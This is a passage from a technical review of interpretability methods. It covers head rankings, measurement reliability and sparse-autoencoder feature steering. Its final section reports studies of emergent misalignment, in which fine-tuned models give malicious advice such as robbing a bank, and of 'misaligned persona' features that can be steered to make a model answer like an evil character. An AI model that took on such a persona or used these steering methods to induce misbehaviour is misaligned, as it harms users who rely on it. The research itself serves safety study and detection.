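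| Order of removal | Largest average loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Patching score | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Similarity to brain recordings | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

Removing heads with high concept scores did more damage than removing random heads in all 17 models. But the effect was about half as large as that of removing heads with high patching scores, and it took more heads to reach. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 125 heads with the highest patching scores, out of 5,120, lowered accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The random heads did not come from the same layers as the selected ones, so some of these differences may be due to which layers the heads were in.

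Attention could be even more misleading. Many heads attended to the one word that differed from the others, which in most of the patterns was also the answer. Removing the 800 heads in Llama-3.1-70B that best fitted this description lowered accuracy only to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it below 50%. Heads with high patching scores often attended to the same word. The induction score also depends only on attention, so the same caution applies.

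### Why a correlation can be both 0.98 and 0.60

For most of these models, Pinier and colleagues estimated patching effects from gradients (attribution patching). They checked the estimate in Llama-3.1-70B by patching each head separately. Across heads, the Pearson correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.983, but the Spearman correlation was 0.60. The two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads, 90% of their top 50 and 91% of their top 150.

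These figures fit together if a few heads have large effects and thousands have almost none. Suppose that 100 heads have effects close to 1, while the other 5,020 scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. Differences among the small effects then make up about 0.5% of the total variance. An estimate that got the 100 large effects right and shuffled all the others would have

- a Pearson correlation of about 0.995, because large effects dominate the variance;
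- a Spearman correlation of about 0.06, because 98% of the heads are out of order;
- a top-100 list identical to the measured one.

The real Spearman correlation is far above 0.06, so the estimate also carries information about heads with smaller effects. If some heads at the top and bottom of the ranking kept their places and the rest were in random order, a correlation of 0.60 would require about 26% of the heads to keep their places.

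The gradient estimate is therefore good enough here for choosing which heads to remove, but not for ranking all of them. The study's Spearman correlation between brain similarity and patching score, taken over all heads, averaged only 0.017 across the models. Errors in ranking the weaker heads could hide a modest relationship, although the removal experiments also suggest that any relationship is weak. Pinier and colleagues checked the estimate in only one model, and Sun and colleagues found lower overlaps when they patched weights, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

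### Two mechanisms, or two stages of one

The simplest explanation for the different lists is that the scores find different mechanisms, one for copying and one for carrying out a task. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture instead that induction is an early form of the function-vector mechanism, and that the scores pick out the same heads at different stages of training. In the seven models they followed through training, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that ended with high function-vector scores had high induction scores earlier, which fell as the function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction, but they note that some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

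Heads may also lose the induction pattern for unrelated reasons. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) retested heads at each checkpoint of three models and found that many early induction heads, including dominant ones, later stopped meeting the criteria. Evidence for the conjecture would have to show that early induction heads become function-vector heads more often than comparable heads in the same layers.

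Ablating heads in a finished model shows only what the model needs at that checkpoint, as Barez and colleagues point out, so it can't settle whether induction heads were needed earlier in training. Şahin and colleagues instead trained two 1B-parameter models, one as usual and one with no training signal from the 31.7% of tokens that copying could predict. The ordinary model developed 12 heads with induction scores above 0.8, and the altered model developed one. After 5,000 steps, the altered model could continue a repeated random sequence only 13% of the time, compared with 94% for the ordinary model. A control trained without signal from the same number of randomly chosen tokens also reached 94%.

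The altered model still learned tasks from examples. It averaged 19.5% accuracy on 34 tasks whose answers don't normally appear in the prompt, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers made sure the right answer never appeared among the examples, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Function-vector heads still formed in the altered model, and its performance on these tasks still depended on them.

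This is strong evidence that a model doesn't need to go through a strong induction stage first. Weak induction could still be enough, because some copying survived, and the evidence doesn't rule out heads changing roles in ordinary training. The two readings are partly compatible, because the groups do different things in a finished model and some function-vector heads may have begun as induction heads.

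How separate the mechanisms look also depends on what counts as induction. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between function-vector heads and "symbolic induction" heads, which continue abstract patterns such as ABA with new symbols. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) added a function vector for that pattern to prompts without examples, and accuracy rose from 1% to 86%. Removing the symbolic induction heads still left accuracy at 65%, so the vector could largely replace what those heads normally provide. By contrast, *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as "1 + 1 = 3". Removing six heads made the model return to ordinary addition, and none of the six was a function-vector head.

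Even the function-vector group may not be one mechanism. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, selected heads that respond to the labels in the examples and separated those that support the right answer from those that oppose it. In three small models and two tasks, removing the opposing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points. Some of the models were barely better than guessing before the removal, so the gains may not carry over to more capable ones. In one case, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one by 0.25, and removing the opposing heads raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups together barely changed it, so an experiment that ablated them as a single group would have found almost no effect.

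## Repeat measurements of the same score

Two scores can rank the same heads differently because they measure different things or because one is noisy. A researcher can separate these explanations by computing each score twice, on different data or with a different random seed, and comparing the two rankings it produces. Published rankings range from closely matching their repeats to barely resembling them.

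### Split-half reliability and the limit on agreement

To measure split-half reliability, a researcher divides the prompts at random into two halves, scores every component on each half, and correlates the two sets of scores. Half the prompts give a noisier score than all of them, so the Spearman–Brown formula adjusts the correlation r between the halves upwards:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r).

Reliability is the share of the variance in a score that comes from real differences between components. The rest is noise, which also lowers the score's correlation with any other score. Suppose two scores measure the same true quantity t, but with independent errors, so that x = t + e₁ and y = t + e₂. Their covariance is still the variance of t, but the errors increase both standard deviations, so the correlation falls below 1. *Reliability and statistical power* gives the general formula:

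observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y).

Suppose an ablation score has a split-half correlation of 0.5 and a gradient score has one of 0.3. Their reliabilities are then 0.67 and 0.46. If both scores measured exactly the same thing, their expected correlation would be the square root of the product of these reliabilities, or 0.55. An observed correlation of 0.50 would therefore imply a true correlation of about 0.90, which is strong rather than moderate agreement. If the observed correlation were 0.05, noise could not explain the disagreement.

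*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how much irrelevant text in the prompt changed the accuracy of eight language models on each question, and found that these changes were almost uncorrelated between models. It used the formula to rule out noise as the explanation. On one benchmark, every model's reliability was at least 0.75, so noise would have reduced a true correlation by at most a quarter. The irrelevant text therefore affects different questions in different models.

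The formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. Scores computed on the same prompts may share errors, and their correlation can then exceed the limit. The formula is also only approximate for Spearman correlations.

### Single neurons and groups of neurons

*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* tested reliability in a small reasoning model with about 251,000 neurons. It ablated neurons one at a time and in groups, measured the change in the model's loss on written-out reasoning, and compared the results from two halves of the texts. The last two columns use the formulas above.

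| Neurons per group | Split-half Spearman | Limit with an equally noisy score | Limit with a noiseless score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

For single neurons, two such scores could measure the same thing and still look almost unrelated. The split-half figures are imprecise, since the study also reports −0.37 for groups of three, and true reliability can't be negative. But reliability stayed above 0.8 for groups larger than 100.

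The median effect of removing one neuron was 0.000024, while rounding errors alone changed the loss by about 0.0001. A ranking of single neurons is therefore largely a ranking of rounding errors. Grouping neurons probably helps because rounding error arises once per run, however many neurons the researcher removes, so it matters less as the combined effect grows.

Removing a group of 100 neurons usually had an effect opposite in sign to the sum of its members' separate effects, and typically only about a tenth as large. The study concludes that the effects of individual neurons cancel out. However, most of the numbers in these sums are smaller than the rounding error, and the sums for all 50 groups have the same sign. A small rounding bias in one direction would produce the same pattern, so the sums are weak evidence about how neurons interact.

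Attention heads are much larger, and their scores can be far more reliable. In the same study, a head ranking based on shuffled reasoning text had a split-half Spearman correlation of 0.98. But a score for "reasoning-specific" heads, which subtracts a head's importance on other text from its importance on reasoning, was too noisy to be useful. Its top-ranked heads differed from those of plain importance about as much as they differed between two halves of the data (0.97 to 1.08 times as much). Without the repeat measurement, the difference between the two rankings would have looked like a real difference between reasoning heads and generally important ones. Subtracting one score from another often lowers reliability, because much of the signal they share cancels while the noise from both remains.

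### The token at which a feature is ablated

An SAE feature is active at many tokens, so a researcher who ablates it has to choose where to measure the effect. Researchers usually choose the token where the feature is most active. Noël (2026) points out in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* that this choice depends on the autoencoder as well as the language model. Suppose two autoencoders contain the same feature, and ablating it in either one changes the output by 5 units at "Paris" and 1 unit at "France". If the feature is most active at "Paris" in one autoencoder and at "France" in the other, the recorded effects will be 5 and 1, and they will differ only because they were measured at different tokens.

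Noël trained six autoencoders on each of two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B. Autoencoders that start from different random weights share only about 30% of their features, so feature 500 in one need not correspond to feature 500 in another. To avoid this problem, Noël gave all six the same starting weights and the same 12 million tokens of text, then varied how they were fitted:

- One was the standard version.
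- Two kept each feature's direction close to its starting direction, one more strictly than the other.
- One learned at a tenth of the usual rate.
- One allowed half as many features to be active at a time.
- One read the text in a different order.

Any two of these autoencoders picked the same token for 13.9% of features in Gemma-2-2B, compared with the 3.5% expected from choosing at random among the tokens where each feature is active. In Gemma-3-1B they agreed on 11.3%. Agreement in Gemma-2-2B fell from 18.1% with 96 passages to 10.0% with 1,536, because a longer text contains more tokens to choose from.

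Noël then measured how much this affects comparisons of features. Some features have larger effects than others in every autoencoder, and some autoencoders give larger effects for every feature, but neither difference changes the ranking of features. The ranking changes only if a feature's effect is unusually large in one autoencoder and not in another, which statisticians call an interaction. The table gives this interaction's share of the variance, which a reader would normally interpret as disagreement between the autoencoders.

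| Model | Each autoencoder's own tokens | Shared tokens | Shared tokens, second selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.9% | 2.4% | 6.3% |

The first two columns of results use the same features, 93 in one model and 53 in the other, all active at enough common tokens in all six autoencoders. The features Noël had to leave out tended to show more disagreement about tokens, so the first column probably understates the problem. The zeros mean the interaction was too small to detect.

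The first rule for choosing shared tokens favoured tokens on which even the least active autoencoder was strongly active, so it may have excluded those the autoencoders disagree about most. Noël tested a second rule that drew candidates from each autoencoder's top tokens, provided all six were active on them. In Gemma-3-1B, about half of the original interaction remained under this rule, so token choice may explain only part of the disagreement in that model. That estimate is less certain because the second rule left fewer features to compare.

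An earlier version of Noël's paper used only each autoencoder's own tokens and concluded that causal importance is not a property of the feature. Noël withdrew this conclusion after measuring at shared tokens. Noël couldn't have corrected the mistake with the original data, because only 49 of 5,436 combinations of feature and token had been measured in all six autoencoders. In those data, differences between tokens for the same feature accounted for 67.4% of the variance, and differences between features accounted for 16.9%. An effect measured at one token is therefore a poor guide to a feature's typical effect, even within one autoencoder.

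The autoencoders in this experiment were small, and autoencoders rarely share a starting point. Noël also compared six that Google had released for Gemma-2-2B, matching features whose directions were similar. Between pairs of these autoencoders, the chosen token was the same for 30–48% of matched features, and for at most about 60% when the features were nearly identical. Disagreement over the token is smaller in these autoencoders but still substantial. The variance analysis can't be repeated on them because it needs autoencoders with a common starting point.

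### Tied scores and the level of comparison

Even without noise, a list of the top ten heads can be arbitrary if many heads have the same score. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with 1,024 attention heads to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary ("dense") model with a sparse one, in which 75% of the weights had to be zero. For each task, they extracted a circuit from each model and gave every head a routing score, the number of the circuit's connections that pass through it.

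On problems that both models solved, their top-ten lists had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.67, so they shared about 80% of their heads. But many heads had equal scores, and the code broke ties by head number. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03. For example, if 100 heads tied for first place in both models, taking the ten with the lowest numbers would give identical lists, while random choices would share only one head on average. In the real comparison, only 31 of the 1,024 heads ever appeared on a list.

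| What the top-ten lists contain | Jaccard overlap, dense and sparse | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Heads by routing score, ties broken by number | 0.666 | 0.005 |
| Heads by routing score, ties broken at random | 0.028 | 0.005 |
| Groups of similar connections | 0.163 | 0.155 |
| Heads by measured ablation effect | 0.006 | 0.005 |

The third row shows why the level of comparison matters. Sheng and Fu grouped connections by layer, by the type of component at each end and by their role in the task. There are far fewer such groups than heads, so lists of groups overlap more by chance. The overlap of 0.163 for groups is therefore no evidence of a shared circuit, even though the much smaller overlap of 0.028 for heads is above chance.

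Chance agreement mattered even more when Sheng and Fu extracted circuits twice from each of two models. In both models, the top-ten lists of connection groups overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80. But for the sparse model, random lists would overlap by about 0.76, roughly as expected if each list were drawn from only eleven or twelve candidates. The order within the lists was much more informative. Agreement between the two orders, measured with extra weight on the top ranks, was 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.4 for random orders.

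They also tested whether heads with high routing scores mattered to the output, using ten high-scoring heads for each of nine tasks. Of these 90 selections, 31 in the dense model and 46 in the sparse model were among the 100 heads with the largest ablation effects on the task. Random selection would give about 9. The routing score is informative, but about two thirds of its selections in the dense model and half in the sparse model are not among the 100 most important heads. Some of its success may come from the layers it favours, since the random selection covered all layers equally.

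When Sheng and Fu ranked heads directly by ablation effect, the dense and sparse models shared just one top-ten head, on one of the nine tasks. The two models may still use similar mechanisms, because separately trained models can implement the same function in different heads. But a claim that they use the *same heads* would depend almost entirely on how the code broke ties.

### New samples, new wordings and new seeds

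Similar problems arise in circuit discovery, where researchers score the connections ("edges") between components and keep the best-scoring ones. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate that should come with a measure of uncertainty. For each prompt, they measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 Small. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the average effect. When they estimated the effects with gradients instead, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

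Averaging over many prompts removes much of this variation. With 100 prompts, a standard deviation of half the average gives a standard error of 5% of the average. An error of that size hardly matters for the strongest edges, but it can move an edge near the cut-off into or out of the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues measured the effect on whole circuits by drawing 100 new datasets with replacement from the original prompts (a bootstrap) and finding a circuit for each. Across three small models and three tasks, the average Jaccard overlap was 0.56, so two circuits shared about 72% of their edges. Paraphrased prompts gave a higher overlap, 0.80, which is surprising because paraphrasing changes the prompts more. Part of the difference may arise because they did not paraphrase the prompts for one of the tasks, subject–verb agreement. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its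 average bootstrap overlap is above 0.8.

Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. For one task, two settings gave circuits with an overlap of 0.086, which Méloux and colleagues describe as almost disjoint. However, one circuit had 10 edges and the other 28, so the overlap could not have exceeded 0.36. An overlap of 0.086 means they shared three edges, or 30% of the smaller circuit. Both circuits disagreed with the full model's answer on about 20% of prompts, so their performance gave no reason to prefer one.

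A better estimate can reduce some of this variation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, replaced the usual approximate formula for integrated gradients with the exact, step-by-step version. The exact version gave circuits that overlapped across separate samples of 1,000 prompts at least as much as those from the usual formula.

Better estimates would not remove the differences they found between sentence templates. When they found a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 Small, the circuits for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups. This need not contradict the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases, because they averaged scores over many prompts before choosing edges. An average over several templates can be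 stable even if it doesn't describe how the model handles any one of them.

Another way to stabilise a circuit is to leave out borderline components. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeatedly deletes random parts of the data and keeps a component only if it is selected often enough. Forty runs with different random seeds gave overlaps above 0.95, even for the least stable image classes. These runs varied only the method's randomness, so they don't show whether a new set of images would give the same circuit.

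Larger models may be harder to measure, but the evidence is mixed. Méloux and colleagues found more variation in the two 1-billion-parameter Llama models than in GPT-2 Small. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared circuits from two halves of the data and found lower overlap for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model than for a 12-billion-parameter one on two tasks. Overlap was consistently high in the Qwen models it tested.

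Some head rankings hardly change when the measurement is repeated. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) used SAEs to rank attention heads in a CLIP image model, then retrained the SAEs with two other random seeds. The rankings had Spearman correlations of at least 0.989, and the selected heads stayed the same. In another model, InternVL, the overlap between two runs fell from 1.0 in the shallowest selected layer to 0.25 in the deepest, and intervening on the selected heads had no effect. The paper suggests that InternVL had no localised circuit. The results fit that explanation, but one model is not enough to establish that unstable rankings predict failed interventions.

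Even if repeat measurements on one model give the same ranking, that ranking may not apply to another model trained in the same way. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) found that heads in the middle layers differed most between training runs, while the vectors that all layers read from and add to were much more stable.

### Why a reproducible ranking can still be wrong

Averaging repeated measurements reduces random errors, but not errors that are the same every time. Breaking ties by head number is an extreme case, because it gives the same list on every run for a reason unrelated to what the heads do. High reliability only raises the limit on how well a score can agree with something else. A score with a reliability of 0.99 could have a correlation of up to 0.995 with the true ablation effect, but it could also have none. For instance, the rankings of weight rows discussed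 later are stable but poor guides to causal effects.

A precise score can also measure the wrong thing. Noël compared rarely active features in a trained autoencoder with similarly rare features in an untrained one. Ablating the trained features changed the model's output about 0.68 times as much as ablating the untrained ones. Dividing each effect by the size of the change that the ablation made to the model's activations raised the ratio to about 1.69. Both 95% confidence intervals excluded 1, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the reversal. The raw change in output partly reflects how strongly a feature is active, and rare features tend to be less active. Repeating only one of these measurements might give the same result each time without revealing that the other gives the opposite result.

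Repeats may also be too similar to reveal a mistake. Several of Noël's findings were statistically significant on 96 passages and held up in subsets of them, but disappeared on 384 passages. Similarly, a researcher who resamples prompts from one sentence template may keep finding the same circuit, even if the model uses a different one for other templates. When Wu and colleagues took a circuit that promoted plural verbs in one sentence and used it to intervene on another, the model favoured singular verbs instead.

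## Autoencoder features that respond to misaligned text and features that produce it

Researchers usually label an SAE feature by reading the text that activates it most. They then steer with it, expecting more text of the same kind. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that the features that best match their input are rarely the best at controlling the output. This matters for safety research, where teams have chosen candidate features by how much their activations changed, then credited a few of them with making a model malicious.

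### Input scores and output scores

Both of Arad and colleagues' scores start from a feature's own tokens. These are the 20 vocabulary items that its direction promotes most when a researcher projects it straight onto the model's output vocabulary. For the input score, they took 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and noted the most activating token in each:

input score = share of those tokens that are among the feature's own 20.

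For the output score, they ran the model on the neutral phrase "In my experience," and amplified the feature strongly. They then took whichever of its 20 tokens ranked highest among the model's predictions. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens,

output score = (1 − r/V) p with the feature amplified, minus the same quantity without.

| Feature's top token | Layer | Input score | Output score | Text under steering |
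|---|---|---|---|---|
| "primary" | 8 | 0.82 | 0.000005 | Repeats "school" |
| "hair" | 22 | 0 | 0.81 | "her hair a mess" |
| "contact" | 18 | 0.87 | 0.22 | Repeats "lenses" |

The "primary" feature detects the word "primary" in the text, and amplifying it enough makes the model continue as if it had just read that word. The "hair" feature activates on other words but makes the model write about hair. The "contact" feature is one of the few with high values on both scores, but even with this feature the model mostly writes the word that tends to follow "contact".

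Arad and colleagues scored 100 features in each layer of two Gemma 2 models, and most were close to zero on at least one score. High input scores were typical of the first half of the layers and high output scores of the last third. Both scores were low in between. A feature with a low output score could still change the tone of a text, or pass information to later layers, without promoting its own 20 tokens.

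Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 roughly doubled steering success, from 0.5–0.6 of the feature's own tokens per generated text to 1.1–1.4. But the score and the test count the same tokens, so the score is almost a short version of the test. AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades steered text for concept, fluency and instruction-following, is more independent. On it, selection raised Arad and colleagues' scores in two layers of the larger model from 0.29 and 0.39 to 0.55 and 0.47, gains of about 1.9 and 1.2 times. The scores with selection are about three times the 0.19 and 0.14 that AxBench reported for SAEs, but selection explains only part of that difference. Dropping features also seems to drop their concepts from the average, which could inflate the result. Prompting alone scored 1.07.

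### Predicting which features can steer

Several 2026 papers try to predict how a feature will steer a model from properties computed beforehand. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly they had to amplify a feature to raise a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features with many close neighbours in the SAE tended to need less amplification. The Spearman correlation between this crowding and the required strength was −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B and between −0.16 and −0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer and the measure of crowding. It disappeared in the deepest layer tested in Gemma-2-2B. The measurements are coarse, because in one typical setting 87 of the 88 features that reached the target did so at one of only three strengths.

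The proposed explanation is that steering a crowded feature also pushes its neighbours. If two directions have a cosine similarity of c, adding α units of one adds about αc units of the other. That could make a crowded feature easy to steer but also imprecise. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measured them for 300 features in each of four models. Crowding was the best predictor in GPT-2 Small, but other properties predicted better in the other three models. When features were chosen by their predicted side effects, those chosen in GPT-2 Small had more consistent effects and disturbed fewer other features. Only the first benefit was clear in Pythia-70M, and only the second in Llama-3.1-8B.

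Scores based on activations don't have a consistent winner either. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered two models with the top features under four such scores. These are their success rates at changing the sentiment of a text:

| Score used to choose features | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 65.6% | 44.4% |
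| Mean difference | 59.7% | 46.9% |
| Difference in how often the feature is active | 47.4% | 47.6% |
| Both differences together | 45.1% | 50.0% |
| No steering | 38.2% | 38.5% |

The order in one model is the reverse of the order in the other, although the differences in Gemma are small. Mean difference came first in both models at making text less toxic.

Liu and colleagues also kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150. They found that some of these sets beat the top 100, and took this as evidence that top-k selection is suboptimal. This evidence is fairly weak, because over 32 draws some sets would beat it by luck even if every feature in that range were equally good. A better argument is that adding features whose directions are close to those of the top features raised success in all 24 comparisons, though typically by only about one percentage point.

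### The "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o

Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on bad behaviour in one narrow area to behave badly in unrelated areas too. Betley and colleagues discovered it by training GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to write insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank.

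To find features behind the change, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features from a middle layer and followed four steps:

1. Run the original and the retrained models on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers.
2. Rank features by how much their average activation rose after training, averaged over nine retrained models, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original model with each of the 1,000 at a fixed strength, and keep those that produce the most misaligned answers.
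4. Adjust the strength for each remaining feature so that at most 10% of answers are incoherent, and compare again.

Ten features remained. The strongest was number 10 in the activation ranking. It responds to speech by morally questionable characters and to jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a persona. Steering with it makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the retrained models reduces their misalignment. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature, and it appears as a "misaligned persona" feature in OpenAI's plain-language account. Unlike in most of Arad and colleagues' cases, the text that activates this feature closely resembles the text it produces.

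The feature is also good for detecting misalignment. The change in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study. Its activation rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Like the sleeper-agent detector, the feature would be useful for detection even if it did not cause anything.

### What the shortlist leaves out

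The ten features ranked 10th, 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd by activation change. Activation change was therefore informative, since four of the ten are in the top 100, where one would be expected by chance. But none of the nine features whose activation rose most are among the ten, and testing only the top 100 would have missed six of the ten.

Steering could only find features that had passed the activation test. That test could miss a feature whose average activation stayed the same but which matters more after training because later layers use it differently. It could also miss a feature whose activation rises sharply on a few tokens but barely changes on average. None of the ten comes from the last 400 places on the shortlist, which suggests that strong features become rarer further down. But more than two million features were not tested, and if one in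 100,000 of them could steer strongly, there would be about 20 more.

The shortlist also excludes every feature whose activation fell. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, reports the same steering test on the 1,000 features with the largest decreases. The feature that fell most is highly active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Adding it back produced the strongest correction of any feature, bringing misalignment below 1% in all the retrained models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. But many of the best correcting features did little to misalign the original model when subtracted. OpenAI suggests that they protect against misalignment, while persona features drive it.

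Two of the ten best correcting features were at positions 860 and 950 in the list of decreases. Because these are so close to the cut-off of 1,000, a longer list would probably have contained more strong features.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. For each kind of bad advice, they took the 200 features whose activation rose most, then chose about 30 per model whose labels suggested themes such as jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm. Of these 126 features, 25 could induce misalignment. A feature's position in the activation ranking did not correlate with its steering effect. This is compatible with the pattern in GPT-4o, because a ranking can help narrow millions of features to hundreds even if it doesn't help order those hundreds.

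Picking features by reading their labels worked better than picking them at random. In the three models where Vetter and colleagues tried 50 random features from the same top 200, the average best misalignment rate was between 0.06% and 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the hand-picked features. The text that activates a feature is therefore some evidence of what the feature produces, although four out of five features with plausible labels could not induce misalignment.

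### Attribution in place of activation change

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tried to remove the shortlist's weakness by choosing features according to their estimated effect. Their method needs only one model. They give it a prompt that sometimes produces a misaligned answer and sometimes an aligned one, and collect one of each.

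Let a be the model's activation vector at a token of the prompt, ā the average vector over many prompts, and d the feature's direction. L is the loss on a given answer, which is higher if the answer is less likely, and g is the gradient of L with respect to a. Replacing the feature's part of the activation with its average value changes the loss by approximately

attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d).

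A positive number means the replacement would make the answer less likely. This is the gradient shortcut from earlier sections, with the dataset average as the baseline. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average this number over the prompt's tokens, subtract the result for the aligned answer from the result for the misaligned one, and average the differences over pairs.

Suppose a · d is 3 on a prompt and its average is 1, and that each unit increase in the feature lowers the loss on the misaligned answer by 0.2 and raises the loss on the aligned answer by 0.1. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the deviation from the average, 2, is the same for both and only the slopes differ. The attributions are 0.4 and −0.2, and the feature's score is their difference, 0.6. The score is thus the feature's deviation from its average multiplied by how much more each unit lowers the loss on the misaligned answer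 than on the aligned one. A feature at its average level on the prompt scores zero, even if its slope is steep.

With an average baseline, a feature can also score for being less active than usual, which is not possible with a baseline of zero. In principle, the method could therefore find a missing assistant feature, but it is doubtful that attribution does this well in practice. When Xie and Al-Moubayed added a sentiment clause to neutral sentences, attributions identified the features whose activation had changed, with an AUROC of 0.79. The AUROC was 0.52, barely above chance, when they instead deleted the one sentiment word from a sentence.

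Dupre la Tour and Mossing ran two case studies. The first used 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on inaccurate health information. The second used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. In each study, they took the top 100 features by attribution and the top 100 by change in activation between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They steered with every feature, adding it to the aligned model or subtracting it from the misaligned one, and had GPT-5 grade the health model's answers.

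In both cases, more features from the attribution list could steer the model towards or away from the bad behaviour, and the average effect was larger. The same feature had the highest attribution both times, and it was also the strongest on either list at producing the behaviour, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. These are presumably percentage points, at least for misalignment, since the aligned model started with no misaligned behaviour.

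The feature named "provocative" responds most to long, emotionally charged political argument, and the tokens it promotes include "outrage", "screaming" and "evil". A researcher who read only the activating text might well have dismissed it as a feature for political commentary.

If attribution were unrelated to steering, the top feature on a list of 100 would also have the strongest steering effect about 1% of the time. This happened in both case studies, so the score carries information about the top of the list. But the two results may share a cause. A direction that makes any text more extreme could raise the score for many kinds of bad behaviour without being the specific mechanism in either case.

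### A comparison that changes more than the score

The two lists differ in their data as well as their formulas:

| | Two models compared | Two answers from one model compared |
|---|---|---|
| Activation change | Tested | Not tested |
| Attribution | Not tested | Tested |

The attribution list was based on answers already sorted into bad and good, while the activation list reflects everything that differs between two models, including changes unrelated to misalignment. The result could therefore come from the better-targeted contrast rather than the choice of score. A researcher could separate these explanations by also comparing activations between bad and good answers, and attributions between the two models. The activations would have to be compared on the answer tokens, much as older neuron rankings by mean difference compare two sets of words, because activations on the shared prompt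 are identical.

A smaller difference is that the attribution formula projects the whole activation vector onto the feature's direction and skips the SAE's encoder, which determines whether a feature is active. Features with similar directions then get similar scores, so one effective direction could fill several places on the list.

Judging features by steering further complicates the comparison, because the effect of a small push on an answer's loss depends only on the slope g · d, not on whether the feature was active on the original prompt. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend the gradient for finding features that *could* best produce an answer, and attribution for features that *did* produce it, but their steering test measures the former. A list ranked by gradient alone might have beaten both of theirs, and the test largely didn't check the part of the formula meant to identify actual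 causes.

A more direct test would be to make the replacement that the formula approximates and measure how much less likely the original misaligned answer becomes. Testing 100 features on the misaligned answers in 35 pairs would take about 3,500 runs, which is feasible. Subtracting a feature from the misaligned model is closer to this test than adding it to the aligned model, but it can remove more than the feature originally contributed.

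I still expect attribution to do better in a fair comparison, because gradient-based scores clearly beat activation scores in Shilov and colleagues' search for neuron communities. But the published comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to the score.

### What steering can judge

Steering a feature tests its effect on the model's output much better than examining the text that activates it. But steering can have larger effects than any that occur in the unsteered model. In Vetter and colleagues' largest model, steering one jailbreak-persona feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, while training on bad advice never produced them more than 35% of the time, so steering at that strength can't simply be reproducing what training did.

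Adding features and subtracting them also give different rankings. In two of the four models, the features that best induced misalignment failed to correct it across the different kinds of bad advice. A feature can therefore be sufficient to produce misaligned answers without being necessary for those the trained model gives. Similarly, Xie and Al-Moubayed found that attributions weakly predicted the size of a steering effect but not its direction. The weights of a simple linear probe predicted the signed effect moderately well (a correlation of 0.41) but not its size.

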